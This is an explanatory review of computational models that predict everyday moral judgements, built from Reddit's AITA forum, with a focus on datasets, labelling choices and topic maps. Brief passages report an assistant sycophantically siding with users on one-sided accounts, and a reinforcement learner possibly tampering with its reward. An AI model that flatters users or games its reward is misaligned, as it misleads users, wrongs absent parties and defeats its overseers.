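# Computational models of human moral judgement for AI agents that deal with people

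## Why an AI agent needs to predict moral judgements

Computational models of moral judgement are programs that take a description of what someone did and predict how other people will judge it, for example as rude, unfair or acceptable. The models covered here predict everyday moral judgements, meaning ordinary people's views of who acted wrongly in common situations such as a family quarrel or a broken promise. Researchers train them largely on quarrels that people have described online. One reason for building them is that AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person as well as answering questions, are often in situations where these judgements matter.

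Suppose a user tells an assistant to write to a friend and cancel on the friend's wedding, which is on Saturday. The message is easy to write, but it could still do harm. The couple will probably feel let down, and so might people the assistant has never heard of, such as a guest who was counting on the user for a lift. How badly they take it depends on the details. People would judge a best man who cancels to go on holiday more harshly than one guest of two hundred who stays at home with a sick child. In some cases they would disagree, because many people think one may back out of an invitation up to the last minute, while many others think that accepting it was a promise. If the user asks the assistant to say they're ill when they aren't, people would also disagree about whether the white lie is acceptable. An assistant that anticipates these reactions can suggest a phone call or point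 out that the lie will probably come out, rather than treating the wedding like a routine appointment.

### What the agent would use a model for

The least demanding use of these predictions is understanding what people say, which often leaves much of a story's moral content unstated. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) describes someone who opened the door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it before the visitor could speak. A friend thought this was rude. A reader who sees only the story's title, about closing the door in a salesperson's face, already guesses that the visit was uninvited. That guess matters to the blame, and all seven people who voted on the story put the salesperson in the wrong. To help an agent understand a speaker, a model has to include the speaker's norms, even those the agent would never act on. For example, an assistant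 that summarises a family's emails should recognise "she finally asked me first" as a complaint.

Predictions of moral judgements have to do more when an agent uses them to choose its own actions. The agent has to compare actions that nobody has taken yet, and often every option is slightly bad, so it needs to know roughly how wrong each one is. Lourie and colleagues observe that it is good to say thank you but imperative not to harm others, and they built a separate dataset of paired actions to capture such differences. The predictions should also stay the same when a description is reworded without changing its meaning. The agent writes the descriptions of its own options, and if it searches through enough of them, it will tend to find ones that the model mistakenly rates well. People disagree about whether even an accurate prediction should settle what the agent does.

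Agents also give advice, usually after hearing only one side of the story. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes conversations in which Claude, the company's assistant, agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account. In others, Claude helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. A model used for advice would have to predict what the absent party might say and detect when that could change the verdict. It would also need to give reasons, because "most people would blame you" is not much help to someone deciding what to do next. And it would have to avoid social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users' actions and self-image more than outside observers would.

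People already ask for this kind of advice, though estimates of how often differ roughly tenfold. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% asked what the person should do in their own life. Of those, 12% were about relationships, or about 4,500 conversations, which is 0.7% of the filtered sample. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of November 2026 on a leaked document, which put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations and interpersonal problems at nearly half of that, or some 7% of all conversations.

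However, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Differences in counting probably explain some of the gap. The 2025 analysis counted messages, whereas the leaked document counted conversations, and its large separate category for "practical guidance" may have included some of the life advice. Anthropic left out anyone who asked for opinions in general terms. OpenAI has not published its figure, so outsiders can't check how it decided what to include. The safest reading is that personal conflicts are a small share of what people bring to these systems, but still a large number in total.

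### What people think, why they think it, and what is right

Predicting that the wedding couple will be hurt belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge right or wrong. Normative ethics (Lourie and colleagues call it "prescriptive") is the study of what is right or wrong, whatever people think. A survey of your friends could refute the descriptive claim that most of them would forgive a white lie about being ill, but no survey could refute the normative claim that the lie would be wrong. A model trained on people's verdicts produces only descriptive claims, though they are easy to mistake for normative ones when the output is the single word "wrong".

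People can also reach the same moral judgement through different reasoning. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall et al., 2022) reproduces a reply to an employer who had asked whether it was wrong to fire a worker after the worker's parents died. The commenter judged the employer to be in the wrong, but for reasons that had little to do with grief. The worker had been back for only two or three weeks, and the employer had never explained the problems or given the worker a chance to improve. The commenter stressed that this wasn't about "having heart" and called the firing a dumb business decision. Somebody else could reach the same verdict out of pity, and a model that predicts only verdicts would be right about both people. But if the worker had ignored three clear warnings before the bereavement, the two people may well disagree, and a model that doesn't capture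 their reasons would have no particular basis for predicting either verdict.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) describes a long-running dispute about whether moral behaviour requires explicit reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues counted behaviour as moral only if an explicit moral principle motivated it. Critics replied that this excludes behaviour without deliberation, such as a driver's split-second swerve. Two of them, Narvaez and Lapsley, argue that much of moral behaviour is automatic and rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. If they are right, an agent programmed with the principles that people profess will miss much of what drives their judgements, and researchers would do better to collect the judgements and infer what drives them.

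### Writing the rules or learning them

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines, has long been divided in roughly this way. In a top-down approach, the designers write down what counts as ethical. Sivill's example is the "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues designed for a military robot. The governor checks each proposed action and allows it only if it falls outside a predefined set of unethical outcomes. The designers defined this set using utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties. This approach is rigorous because an engineer can trace each decision to the rule that produced it. But somebody has to choose the theory, philosophers have not agreed on one, and different engineers have interpreted the same theories differently. Sivill reports that doubts about whether such systems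 could work in practice turned attention towards bottom-up approaches, in which the system learns from examples or experience.

Abel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the most moral decision. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The designers don't have to write down every rule, but they still have to specify the reward, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent machine might tamper with its reward instead of earning it. This worry applies only to some reinforcement learning systems, but according to Sivill, it moved researchers towards models that restore some explicit structure.

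A model by Kim and colleagues shows what the compromise looks like. It predicts whether a person would have a self-driving car swerve, given who stands in each lane. Each outcome gets a utility, which is a weighted sum of features such as the presence of a child or an old man. If $U$ is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying in lane, then

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}$$

so a person who sees no difference between the outcomes swerves half the time, and the probability climbs towards 1 as swerving looks better. The designers choose the features and the form of the equation, and the data supply the weights. Each person has their own weights, which the model assumes to be scattered around the average of a group such as a country or culture, so that a few answers from one person go a long way. Sivill adapted the model to a German driving-simulator study that 201 people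 had completed, and it predicted 82% of their choices. Sivill puts less weight on that number than on the assumptions underneath it, particularly the assumption that people's values cluster in a neat bell curve around their group's norm.

A more basic limit is that the model needs a list of relevant features. Sivill's version needed six for a driver in a simulator choosing between two lanes, and nobody has a list of six features that covers a situation like a wedding.

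### The argument for starting with ordinary quarrels

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that research on moral judgement has relied heavily on trolley problems, thought experiments in which one must sacrifice one person to save several. Few people will ever sacrifice a stranger or allocate a kidney, but nearly everyone will have to deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding or a bitter dispute about the office fridge. They argue that small conflicts like these preoccupy most people most of the time. Many of these conflicts are closer to what the philosopher Julia Driver called morally charged situations, in which neither option is required but one will earn praise and the other blame, than to dilemmas in the strict philosophical sense, where a person has two duties and can fulfil only one. Choosing whether to attend a wedding at some inconvenience might be a morally charged situation.

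Nguyen and colleagues also object to how researchers usually collect judgements. Laboratories give their subjects a ready-made problem, and the subjects know that an experimenter is watching. In life, people first have to work out what the problem is, and then they argue about it with peers. So Nguyen and colleagues, like Lourie and colleagues before them, turned to r/AmItheAsshole (AITA). On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

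This is a thin argument about AI, though. Nguyen and colleagues are mainly interested in philosophy and psychology, and they mention AI in only one sentence of their introduction, where they suggest that understanding everyday dilemmas could help in designing systems "capable of fluid interaction in complex human environments". They also warn that the forum's users are self-selected and represent neither Reddit nor the general population. Their argument does support studying everyday dilemmas, because an agent that helps with people's ordinary affairs will encounter these far more often than trolley problems.

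Lourie and colleagues separate two problems. People must decide which norms to build into AI systems, and the systems must be able to anticipate the norms of the communities they work in. Their work addresses only the second problem. This seems right, because an agent needs that ability whichever norms people choose. For example, an agent designed never to lie must still foresee that "I have found something I would rather do on Saturday" will hurt the friend, or it will not look for a kinder message that is also true.

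Lourie and colleagues add that a model should predict how opinion divides as well as the most common verdict, because people disagree about many real situations. In the case of the wedding message, if nearly everyone would condemn the cancellation, the assistant should say so before sending anything. If opinion would be evenly split, the assistant has much less reason to object, and it is more useful to know which side the friend is likely to take. The approach is weakest at predicting the friend's view, because the friend may not belong to the community that supplied the data. They warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and urge developers to consider their own users' norms before deploying a model.

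Neither group put a model into a working agent to see whether the agent behaved better. They argue that an agent needs to predict moral judgements, but it is reasonable to ask whether something simpler would meet that need.

### Could the agent follow rules, or just ask?

Fixed rules have advantages. Developers can inspect them, users can learn them, and for a few serious matters, such as helping someone stalk an ex, everyone probably wants a rule with no exceptions. But fixed rules soon prove inadequate in ordinary conflicts. Under "Keep your promises", the parent of the sick child and the best man would both be in the wrong. By the time designers have added exceptions for illness, notice, closeness and hardship, they are well on the way to building a model of moral judgement by hand.

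Data from Lourie and colleagues give some idea of how well a simple rule can predict moral judgements. The researchers paired short descriptions of actions at random and had crowd workers pick the less ethical action in each pair. In the training data, workers picked the action whose main verb was "lying" in 132 of 180 pairs. A rule that always ranks the lie as worse would have been wrong in the other 48, a little over a quarter. The workers didn't necessarily approve of those lies, only judged the alternative less ethical, but an agent choosing between unwelcome options has to make the same kind of comparison. "Lying" is also one of the more informative verbs. The most common verb, "wanting", belonged to the more ethical action 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

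Asking the user each time looks more promising, and for some things it is plainly correct. Only the user knows how close the friendship is or why Saturday has become impossible. By Faisal's account, OpenAI staff found that ChatGPT would start analysing people's relationships without gathering enough context, so more questions would be an improvement. The decision about whether to go to the wedding is also the user's to make.

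Users can't reliably tell an agent how other people will react. They often bring it a conflict because they don't know how the other side will take it, and those who feel sure have considered only one version of the story. If the agent asks whether a friend would mind and the user says no, it has learned only what the user hopes. Asking about everything is also impractical, because an agent that handles a person's correspondence makes dozens of small choices about tone, timing and what to leave out, and nobody wants to approve each one. The agent has to pick out the few that are worth an interruption, which requires some idea of what other people would mind.

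## How a forum quarrel becomes a labelled example

Most researchers who model everyday moral judgement take their examples from the forum AITA, where people have been describing their own quarrels and judging other people's since 2013. It had 2.8 million visitors a week in August 2026, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Before a program can learn much from a thread, somebody has to decide which text the program will read, which comments count as votes and how to add the votes up. Some of these decisions can change the verdict on a narrator from guilty to innocent.

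### How the forum reaches a verdict

The title of a narrator's post must begin with "AITA" or, for something they are only thinking of doing, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). The posting instructions, quoted in The New Daily (2024), invite people to describe "any non-violent conflict" and to "give us both sides of the story", although only the narrator writes the post. Moderators enforce further rules. The Ringer (2020) counted 14 and called "Be Civil" the most important. According to Qatar Tribune's *Can democracy work on the internet*, narrators must also accept the judgement they get and may post only about conflicts between people. The rules narrow the data before any researcher sees them. For example, they exclude someone's private doubts about whether to go on eating meat, because those doubts are not a conflict with another person.

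In one suitable quarrel, a friend complained that the narrator had closed the door on an insurance salesperson. The narrator explains that the visitor's uniform and flyers made the purpose of the visit clear, and that the narrator already had insurance. The narrator answers the complaint by saying that a quick no saved both narrator and salesperson time, and ends the post by asking "So, AITA?"

Readers reply with one of five tags: YTA (the narrator is wrong), NTA (the other party is wrong), ESH (everyone is wrong), NAH (no one is wrong) or INFO (the reader needs more information). Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) report in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* that commenters must also explain their choice, and that the average comment ran to 57 words. Only tags in top-level comments, those that reply directly to the post, count towards the verdict.

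NTA stands for "not the asshole", which leaves open whether anybody else was. Researchers read it as blaming the other party, because NAH exists for cases where no one was at fault. Lourie and colleagues call the class "OTHER", and van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, translate the tag as "Other At Fault" for the 2,939 posts they collected from early 2025. Commenters may use the tag more loosely. All seven people who judged the salesperson post chose NTA, but some may have meant only that the narrator had done nothing wrong, not that the man was wrong to knock.

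Readers also vote on the comments. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) explain that the guideline is to upvote comments one agrees with and downvote only spam and off-topic remarks. Botzer and colleagues, however, describe readers as downvoting judgements they disagree with. What a score means depends on whether readers follow the guideline. If 100 readers upvote a comment and 60 others object to its verdict, it scores 100 if everyone follows the guideline and 40 if all 60 downvote it.

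After 18 hours, a bot finds the comment with the highest score and displays its tag on the post as the flair. (Nguyen and colleagues cite the forum's own FAQ for the 18-hour delay, but The Ringer reported 24 hours.) The bot doesn't count how many commenters chose each tag, and voters may have upvoted the top comment partly for a good explanation or a good joke.

### Building Scruples from the threads

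Lourie and colleagues built the Anecdotes part of their Scruples dataset from these threads, covering November 2018 to April 2019. They started from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit, and wrote rules to remove material such as deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts. Of the 625 posts they checked by hand, 56% needed to be removed.

The next step was to recover the original stories. Narrators can edit a post after reading the comments, and an edit such as "OK, I accept that I was wrong" would reveal the answer. A model trained on the edited text could score well by detecting apologies, without learning anything about the quarrel. Machine learning researchers call this data leakage. The forum has a bot that copies each post into the comments as the narrator first submitted it. Lourie and colleagues used the bot's copy as the text and discarded any post for which they couldn't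 find one.

The title also showed whether the event had happened ("AITA") or might happen ("WIBTA"). The rest of the title usually summarised what the narrator did, so a series of rules rewrote it as a short phrase such as "not offering to pick up my friend". This worked for 94% of the anecdotes. The salesperson post needed hardly any rewriting because its title was already "Closing the door in a salespersons face?"

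To collect the judgements, a program searched the top-level comments for tags. It used regular expressions, which are patterns that match a piece of text and its variants, so it could recognise "everybody sucks here" as ESH even with a typing mistake. If a comment contained several tags, the program took the first one unless a word such as "but" or "however" signalled a change of mind. This rule correctly handles a commenter who writes NTA and then insults everyone who voted YTA. But it would record a plain NTA for a comment that begins "50% NTA, 50% YTA", which Chen and colleagues quote from another set of threads.

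Lourie and colleagues also labelled 625 comments by hand to see how often the program was right. For each tag they measured precision, the share of the comments marked with that tag that really expressed it, and recall, the share of the comments really expressing it that the program found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

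F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A program that marked every comment NTA would have perfect recall for NTA, but its precision would be about 54%, the share of comments with that verdict, and its F1 would be about 70%. The actual program's F1 averaged 92% across the five tags.

| Tag | Who is wrong | Share of judgements | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | The narrator | 29.8% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
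| NTA | The other party | 54.4% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| ESH | Everyone | 4.8% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| NAH | No one | 8.9% | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| INFO | Unclear, more information needed | 2.1% | 93% | 78% | 85% |

The shares come from 2,500 anecdotes that Lourie and colleagues set aside for tuning their models, and they count individual judgements, not winning verdicts. The program is accurate enough for most purposes, but it missed about one in seven NAH comments and only about one in seventeen NTA comments, so the data probably understate how often people thought nobody was to blame. The size of this bias is uncertain because the hand-checked sample can't have contained more than a few dozen NAH comments.

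The finished Anecdotes contain 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements. The mean is 19 judgements per story, but the median is only eight because a few stories attracted thousands. The entry for the salesperson consists of the title, the text, the type (it really happened) and five counts, with seven for OTHER and zero for the rest. Lourie and colleagues call these counts "scores", which is confusing because they are numbers of commenters, unrelated to Reddit's scores.

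Seven or eight votes are enough to show that a story isn't hopelessly one-sided, if they disagree, but they give only a rough idea of how the community divides. Suppose only 65% of AITA's users would have sided with the narrator against the salesperson. Seven of them chosen at random would still be unanimous about one time in twenty. If opinion on some other story divides 60 to 40, eight random voters will give the minority view a majority 17% of the time. With 50 voters, that falls to about 6%. (Real commenters can read each other's answers first, which makes matters worse.)

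Researchers who require more votes per post lose most of their posts. Chen and colleagues wanted at least 50 tagged comments on each, and 9,998 of 102,998 posts qualified. They used 135 of these, with 54,827 judgements in total. Lourie and colleagues accepted fewer votes per post to keep more posts, which suits a model that has to learn from many kinds of quarrel and can tolerate noise in each one.

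### One thread, three labels

Counting commenters is only one way to sum up a thread. Consider an invented one with ten tagged comments. Six say NTA, with scores of 20, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 2. Four say YTA, with scores of 90, 8, 4 and 3. A researcher could label it in any of these ways:

| Label | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flair | Take the tag of the highest-scoring comment | YTA |
| Share of commenters | Count each tagged comment once | 60% NTA, 40% YTA |
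| Score-weighted share | Count each tagged comment in proportion to its score | 34% NTA, 66% YTA |

If comment $i$ has score $s_i$, the score-weighted share for YTA is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{YTA}} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i} = \frac{90+8+4+3}{160} \approx 66\%$$

So most commenters cleared the narrator, but the forum's official flair would be YTA. The comment with 90 points accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the flair would be NTA and the weighted share for YTA would be 21%. The flair and the weighted share can also favour different verdicts. If the top comment had scored 30, the flair would still be YTA, but 55% of the weight would be on NTA.

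All seven commenters on the salesperson post agreed, so every labelling method gives the same answer. The choice of method matters in divided threads, where a model would also be most useful.

Nguyen and colleagues use the flair, or the highest-scoring comment if a post has no valid flair. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) uses the highest-scoring comment for all of its 94,970 posts. This should usually give the same verdict as the flair, but voting can continue after the bot sets the flair at 18 hours, so an archive may show a different comment on top. Lourie and colleagues use the share of commenters, as do Chen and colleagues. Betti and colleagues weight each tag by score, give the post the tag with the largest total, and discard posts whose total weight is below 10.

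Other researchers treat each comment, rather than the whole thread, as an example. Botzer and colleagues collected 1,260,818 tagged comments from 7,500 posts and trained a program to tell from a comment's wording whether it blames the narrator. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) labels single comments too, keeping only YTA and NTA. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) also records who wrote each comment. Its 364,000 verdicts come from 104,000 people, about 13,000 of whom gave more than five, so a model can learn that one person is harsher than another.

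The share of commenters behind each verdict is the most natural label for an assistant that needs to know how opinion will divide, because each comment is roughly one person's view. It leaves out readers who voted without commenting. Betti and colleagues weighted comments by votes to include them, but a reader can upvote ten comments or none, so a verdict with 66% of the weight doesn't necessarily have the support of 66% of the people. The flair is the best label for predicting what AITA will display, but it isn't obviously good for anything else.

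Even overall rates of blame depend on whether a researcher counts posts or comments. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022), about 25% of posts had a verdict against the narrator, but 33% of comments did. The posts and comments came from separate collections, and the comments had to have a score of at least 3, which may explain some of the gap. Two other causes seem likely. A thread that splits 70 to 30 in the narrator's favour counts as one post with a favourable verdict, but its dissenting comments are still counted among the comments. Posts with a verdict against the narrator also get more comments. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 108 on posts with a YTA flair and 79 on those with NTA.

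Researchers often simplify the tags as well. Nguyen, Botzer, Betti, Chen and their colleagues all merge YTA with ESH, and NTA with NAH, which leaves only the question of whether the narrator was at fault. Merging can change the verdict. If four commenters say NTA, three say YTA and three say ESH, NTA is the most common tag, but after merging, the narrator is at fault by six votes to four. Merging also discards the other party's share of the blame, which anyone trying to settle the quarrel would want to know. Unfortunately, researchers usually drop INFO altogether. An assistant that gives advice has to recognise when it hasn't heard enough, and INFO comments are the forum's only direct record of people noticing that.

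No version of the tags shows how sure people were. Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate the confidence of each comment, after checking its ratings against those of four human annotators on 200 other comments. In one of their threads, the narrator had called a friend fat after the friend called the narrator a twig. A narrow majority, 54%, blamed the narrator, but only 39% of their comments sounded certain, compared with 90% on the other side. A count of tags would show a nearly even split but not this difference in confidence.

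### What other kinds of data offer

AITA gives researchers real quarrels in the words of somebody who was there, but no control over what happens in them. Researchers get that control by writing vignettes, short invented stories for laboratory experiments. A researcher who wants to know whether people judge men more harshly than women can change "he" to "she" and leave everything else alone. Clifford and colleagues published a standardised set of vignettes in 2015, designed to bring out particular moral concerns.

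The same question is much harder to answer with forum posts. Betti and colleagues had 33,421 posts in which narrators gave their age and gender, and searched them for pairs of similar stories, one by a man and one by a woman. Even with a fairly loose definition of similarity, they found only 699 pairs, which used about 6% of the men's posts. People who checked 100 of these pairs considered only a little over 60% of them similar. In a vignette experiment, the pairs would have matched perfectly. Researchers can also collect as many judgements of each vignette as the budget allows, all from people who haven't seen anyone else's answer. But somebody has to write every vignette, so there are few of them, and they leave out most of the history and mixed motives that make real quarrels hard to judge.

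The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, is still more controlled but less realistic. Participants around the world chose between two outcomes of a crash involving a self-driving car. Because the scenarios vary a limited set of features, such as who is in danger, researchers can combine answers to different scenarios without needing many votes on any one crash. They can also compare countries and fit models that give each feature a weight. However, participants could not answer that nobody was at fault or that they needed to know more. The crashes also don't involve promises, apologies or old grudges, so a model could predict every choice correctly and still be unable to identify why a friend is upset about a wedding.

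For the Dilemmas, one part of Scruples, paid crowd workers read short descriptions of two actions and picked the less ethical one. Lourie and colleagues took the actions from the titles of AITA posts, used each action at most twice, and recruited the workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library action as less ethical.

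There are 10,000 of these pairs, each with five judgements, or ten in the portions reserved for tuning and testing. Fixing the number of judgements makes the cases easy to compare and prevents a few popular ones from dominating, as they can in the Anecdotes. But five or ten judgements is still a small number, and the workers were a selected group. Lourie and colleagues first screened them by estimating each person's reliability from how well their answers agreed with other people's. This removes workers who click at random, but it might also remove some with unusual moral views.

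The greatest loss is context. A worker who sees "closing the door in a salesperson's face" doesn't know about the uniform, the flyers or the "Sorry, not interested", and has to imagine a typical case. The parsley would be a different matter if the roommate were allergic to it. But short phrases let researchers test whether a model has learned simple moral distinctions without testing whether it can follow a long story. Lourie and colleagues found that their models did much better on the Dilemmas than on the Anecdotes, and suspect that most of the difficulty was in following the stories.

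Social Chemistry, which Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, also starts from one-line situations but asks people for more than a vote. Its basic unit is the rule of thumb, a short statement of a norm that applies to the situation. For the salesperson, one might be "It's rude to close the door on someone who is about to speak", and another "You don't have to listen to a sales pitch at home". According to Nguyen and colleagues, the project covers whether an action is good or bad, which moral foundations it involves (basic concerns such as care and fairness), how much cultural pressure people would expect, and whether they assume it is legal. This gives a model something closer to reasons, and separates what is illegal from what is merely rude. But a list of rules doesn't show which one takes priority when they conflict, or how many people would side with each. Researchers have to get that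 from the votes. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* went back to 21,000 AITA posts that Social Chemistry had used, and recovered the full stories and an average of about 17 verdicts on each.

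## What people's everyday moral conflicts are about

A model that learns from AITA learns only about the kinds of conflict people post there. Two research groups have mapped these conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues used a program that groups posts with similar vocabulary, so the groups mostly reflect the setting of a quarrel, such as a wedding, a car or a shared kitchen. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) had people read posts and record what somebody might have done wrong, such as breaking a promise.

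### Grouping posts by their words

Nguyen and colleagues first tried sorting posts by hand. Six of them read 20 posts each and wrote down categories, but they agreed only about 30% of the time, and most posts seemed to belong in several categories. They also couldn't tell how many more categories, such as gyms or churches, a larger sample might have contained. So they used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. They downloaded 148,691 posts and kept the 108,307 that had a proper title, at least 50 words, at least ten comments and a verdict. They trained the model on the 102,998 posts written before 2020 and tested it on the rest.

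A topic model works from word counts and ignores word order. It treats each post as a mixture of clusters, and each cluster as a list of words with a probability for each. Nobody tells the program what the clusters are. It adjusts the mixtures and the lists together until they account for the words in the posts as well as possible, using the formula

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{post}) = \sum_k P(\text{word} \mid \text{cluster } k)\, P(\text{cluster } k \mid \text{post})$$

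Suppose a post is 70% about driving and 30% about money. If "gas" makes up 2% of the words in the driving cluster and 0.5% in the money cluster, its expected share of the words in the post under the model is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 1.55%.

The program outputs lists of words such as "car, drive, ride, pick, gas, driver", and people have to decide what each list means. A standard statistical measure gave the best score to about 40 clusters, but several of those were huge and vague, so Nguyen and colleagues set the number to 70. Three of the researchers then independently named each cluster from its top ten words and six sample posts. They chose the same name for 17 clusters and near-synonyms for 41, settled nine by discussion and gave up on three. All three had called one cluster "family", but they renamed it "death" because most of its posts were about relatives who had died. After they merged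 clusters with the same name, they had 47 topics covering about 94% of the posts.

The topics are grouped under five headings, only to make the list easier to read: identities (people and their relationships, such as family), aspects (how someone does something, such as manners), processes (things that go on indefinitely, such as a couple's sex life), events (single occasions, such as a wedding) and things (everything else). The largest topics were communication, with 9,803 posts, and relationships, with 8,536. The number of posts about communication suggests that people often object to how someone did something, such as cancelling by text, as much as to what they did.

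Researchers can also use the map to choose varied test cases. Chen and colleagues used it to spread their 135 dilemmas over 32 topics. They left out rare topics and potentially distressing ones such as death and race.

### Two topics are better than one

To check the topic names, Nguyen and colleagues asked 285 crowd workers which topics described a post. Workers could tick one or more of the four topics the model rated most likely, or "none of the above". On posts the model wasn't trained on, 59% of answers included the top-rated topic, and 82% included at least one of the top two. This test is a little generous, because the model supplied all the options. But when the researchers replaced the third and fourth topics with random ones, people ticked each random topic only about 8% of the time, so the names do describe the posts.

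People ticked 1.75 topics per post on average, and the model's top two topics usually had similar probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most dilemmas combine at least two topics and that a pair describes a post better than a single topic. But the average depends on the options offered. It fell to 1.43 when two of the four options were random, so one topic was apparently enough for many posts.

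Some pairs of topics occur together more often than chance would predict for obvious reasons, such as restaurants with food. Others seem to be combinations that cause trouble, such as race with jokes, or children with religion. The most interesting pairs, such as restaurants and music, combine topics that have little to do with morality. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these dilemmas arise from background social expectations. In one thread they reproduce, the narrator had married a black man and not told her racist family. Her husband expected her to tell them, but she wanted to avoid a scene on a rare visit home. The conflict arose only from the combination of her family's racism and her husband's expectation. The top comment blamed her for putting her family's reaction ahead of her husband's wishes, while another put all the blame on the family.

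The pair of topics also affects what counts against the narrator. Nguyen and colleagues checked which lists of related words went with blame in the ten most common pairs. Words to do with independence went with less blame in posts about communication and money, but with more blame in posts about time and work. This may be because paying your own way looks responsible, while acting independently at work can leave colleagues with the consequences. The evidence for any one word list is weak, since 112 of the 500 correlations they show were statistically significant and about 25 would be by chance alone. Pairs also differed in how often the narrator got the blame, but the researchers saw no clear trend.

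They connect their findings to the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that moral considerations don't simply add up, because the presence of one can change how much another matters. This is a problem for a model that gives each feature a fixed weight, like the one Kim and colleagues built for self-driving cars. To account for how topics interact, its designers would need to add a weight for each pair. The 47 topics make 1,081 pairs, most of which have fewer than 100 posts to learn from.

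### A catalogue of possible wrongs

Vocabulary is a poor guide to what someone may have done wrong. One narrator asked about telling "just a few lies" in PhD applications by inventing research experience. The topic model's top four topics for the post were education, school, money and mental health. None of the model's 47 topics is lying, promises or fairness. Lying, for example, has no vocabulary of its own because people lie about all sorts of things.

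Yudkin and colleagues built their catalogue to capture this. Three of them read about 400 posts, listed the kinds of wrong at issue, then tested and extended the list on 100 more. They ended up with 29 types, grouped under six themes: fairness and proportionality, feelings, harm and offence, honesty, relational obligation, and social norms. The distinctions are quite fine. Jumping a queue is a matter of procedural fairness, splitting the rent is one of distributive fairness, and paying your mother back is one of reciprocal fairness. The PhD applicant's lies would count as "misrepresentation".

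Next, 1,227 people applied the catalogue to 5,090 posts, with three or four readers for nearly every post. Readers ticked 2.76 types per post on average, and at least two of them agreed on a type on 88% of posts, though three readers who each ticked three types at random would do so about 66% of the time. Readers also rated how well each type fitted, and a type's score was its share of all the points readers gave the post. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict these scores from the text. On the six themes, its predictions correlated with the readers' scores at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.58 for a single human reader. The researchers used the model to label the remaining 364,071 of the 369,161 posts.

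The most common type of conflict, found in 44.2% of posts, was relational transgression (doing something in a relationship that the other person disapproves of). A post could involve several types, and 35.7% involved overreacting to someone's behaviour, 24.0% relational omission (not doing what the other person wants or expects) and 22.9% unintended harm. There is little research on some common types, such as telling a hurtful truth (14.3%) and having a feeling that one perhaps shouldn't have (12.7%). The exact percentages depend on the cut-off the researchers used to count a type as present, but the broad picture is probably right.

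### Which types people condemn

For each post in which the narrator was the one who had acted (89% of posts), Yudkin and colleagues calculated a negative evaluation, the share of verdicts, weighted by comment score, that put the narrator at fault. The average was 31%. Counting each comment once gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.96, so the choice of weighting matters less across the whole forum than it can in a single thread.

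| Type | What the narrator may have done | Average negative evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Cheated in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Misrepresentation | Been deliberately dishonest | 43.2% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgement on someone | 42.7% |
| Intentional harm | Hurt or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Concealment | Held back information | 35.1% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
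| Relational transgression | Done something the other person disapproves of | 32.7% |
| Private emotion | Had a wrong or excessive feeling that nobody knows about | 28.1% |
| Relational omission | Not done what the other person wants or expects | 23.6% |

Much of this agrees with laboratory research, in which people condemn deliberate harm more than accidents, and lying more than keeping quiet. The researchers were surprised that judgmentalness ranked so high, and suggest that people who judge others may come across as self-righteous or hypocritical.

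However, a post's type does little to predict how strongly it is condemned. Even for cheating, the average is below half. The gap between cheating and intentional harm is only 0.15 standard deviations, so if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen cheating post would be condemned more than a randomly chosen intentional-harm post only about 54% of the time.

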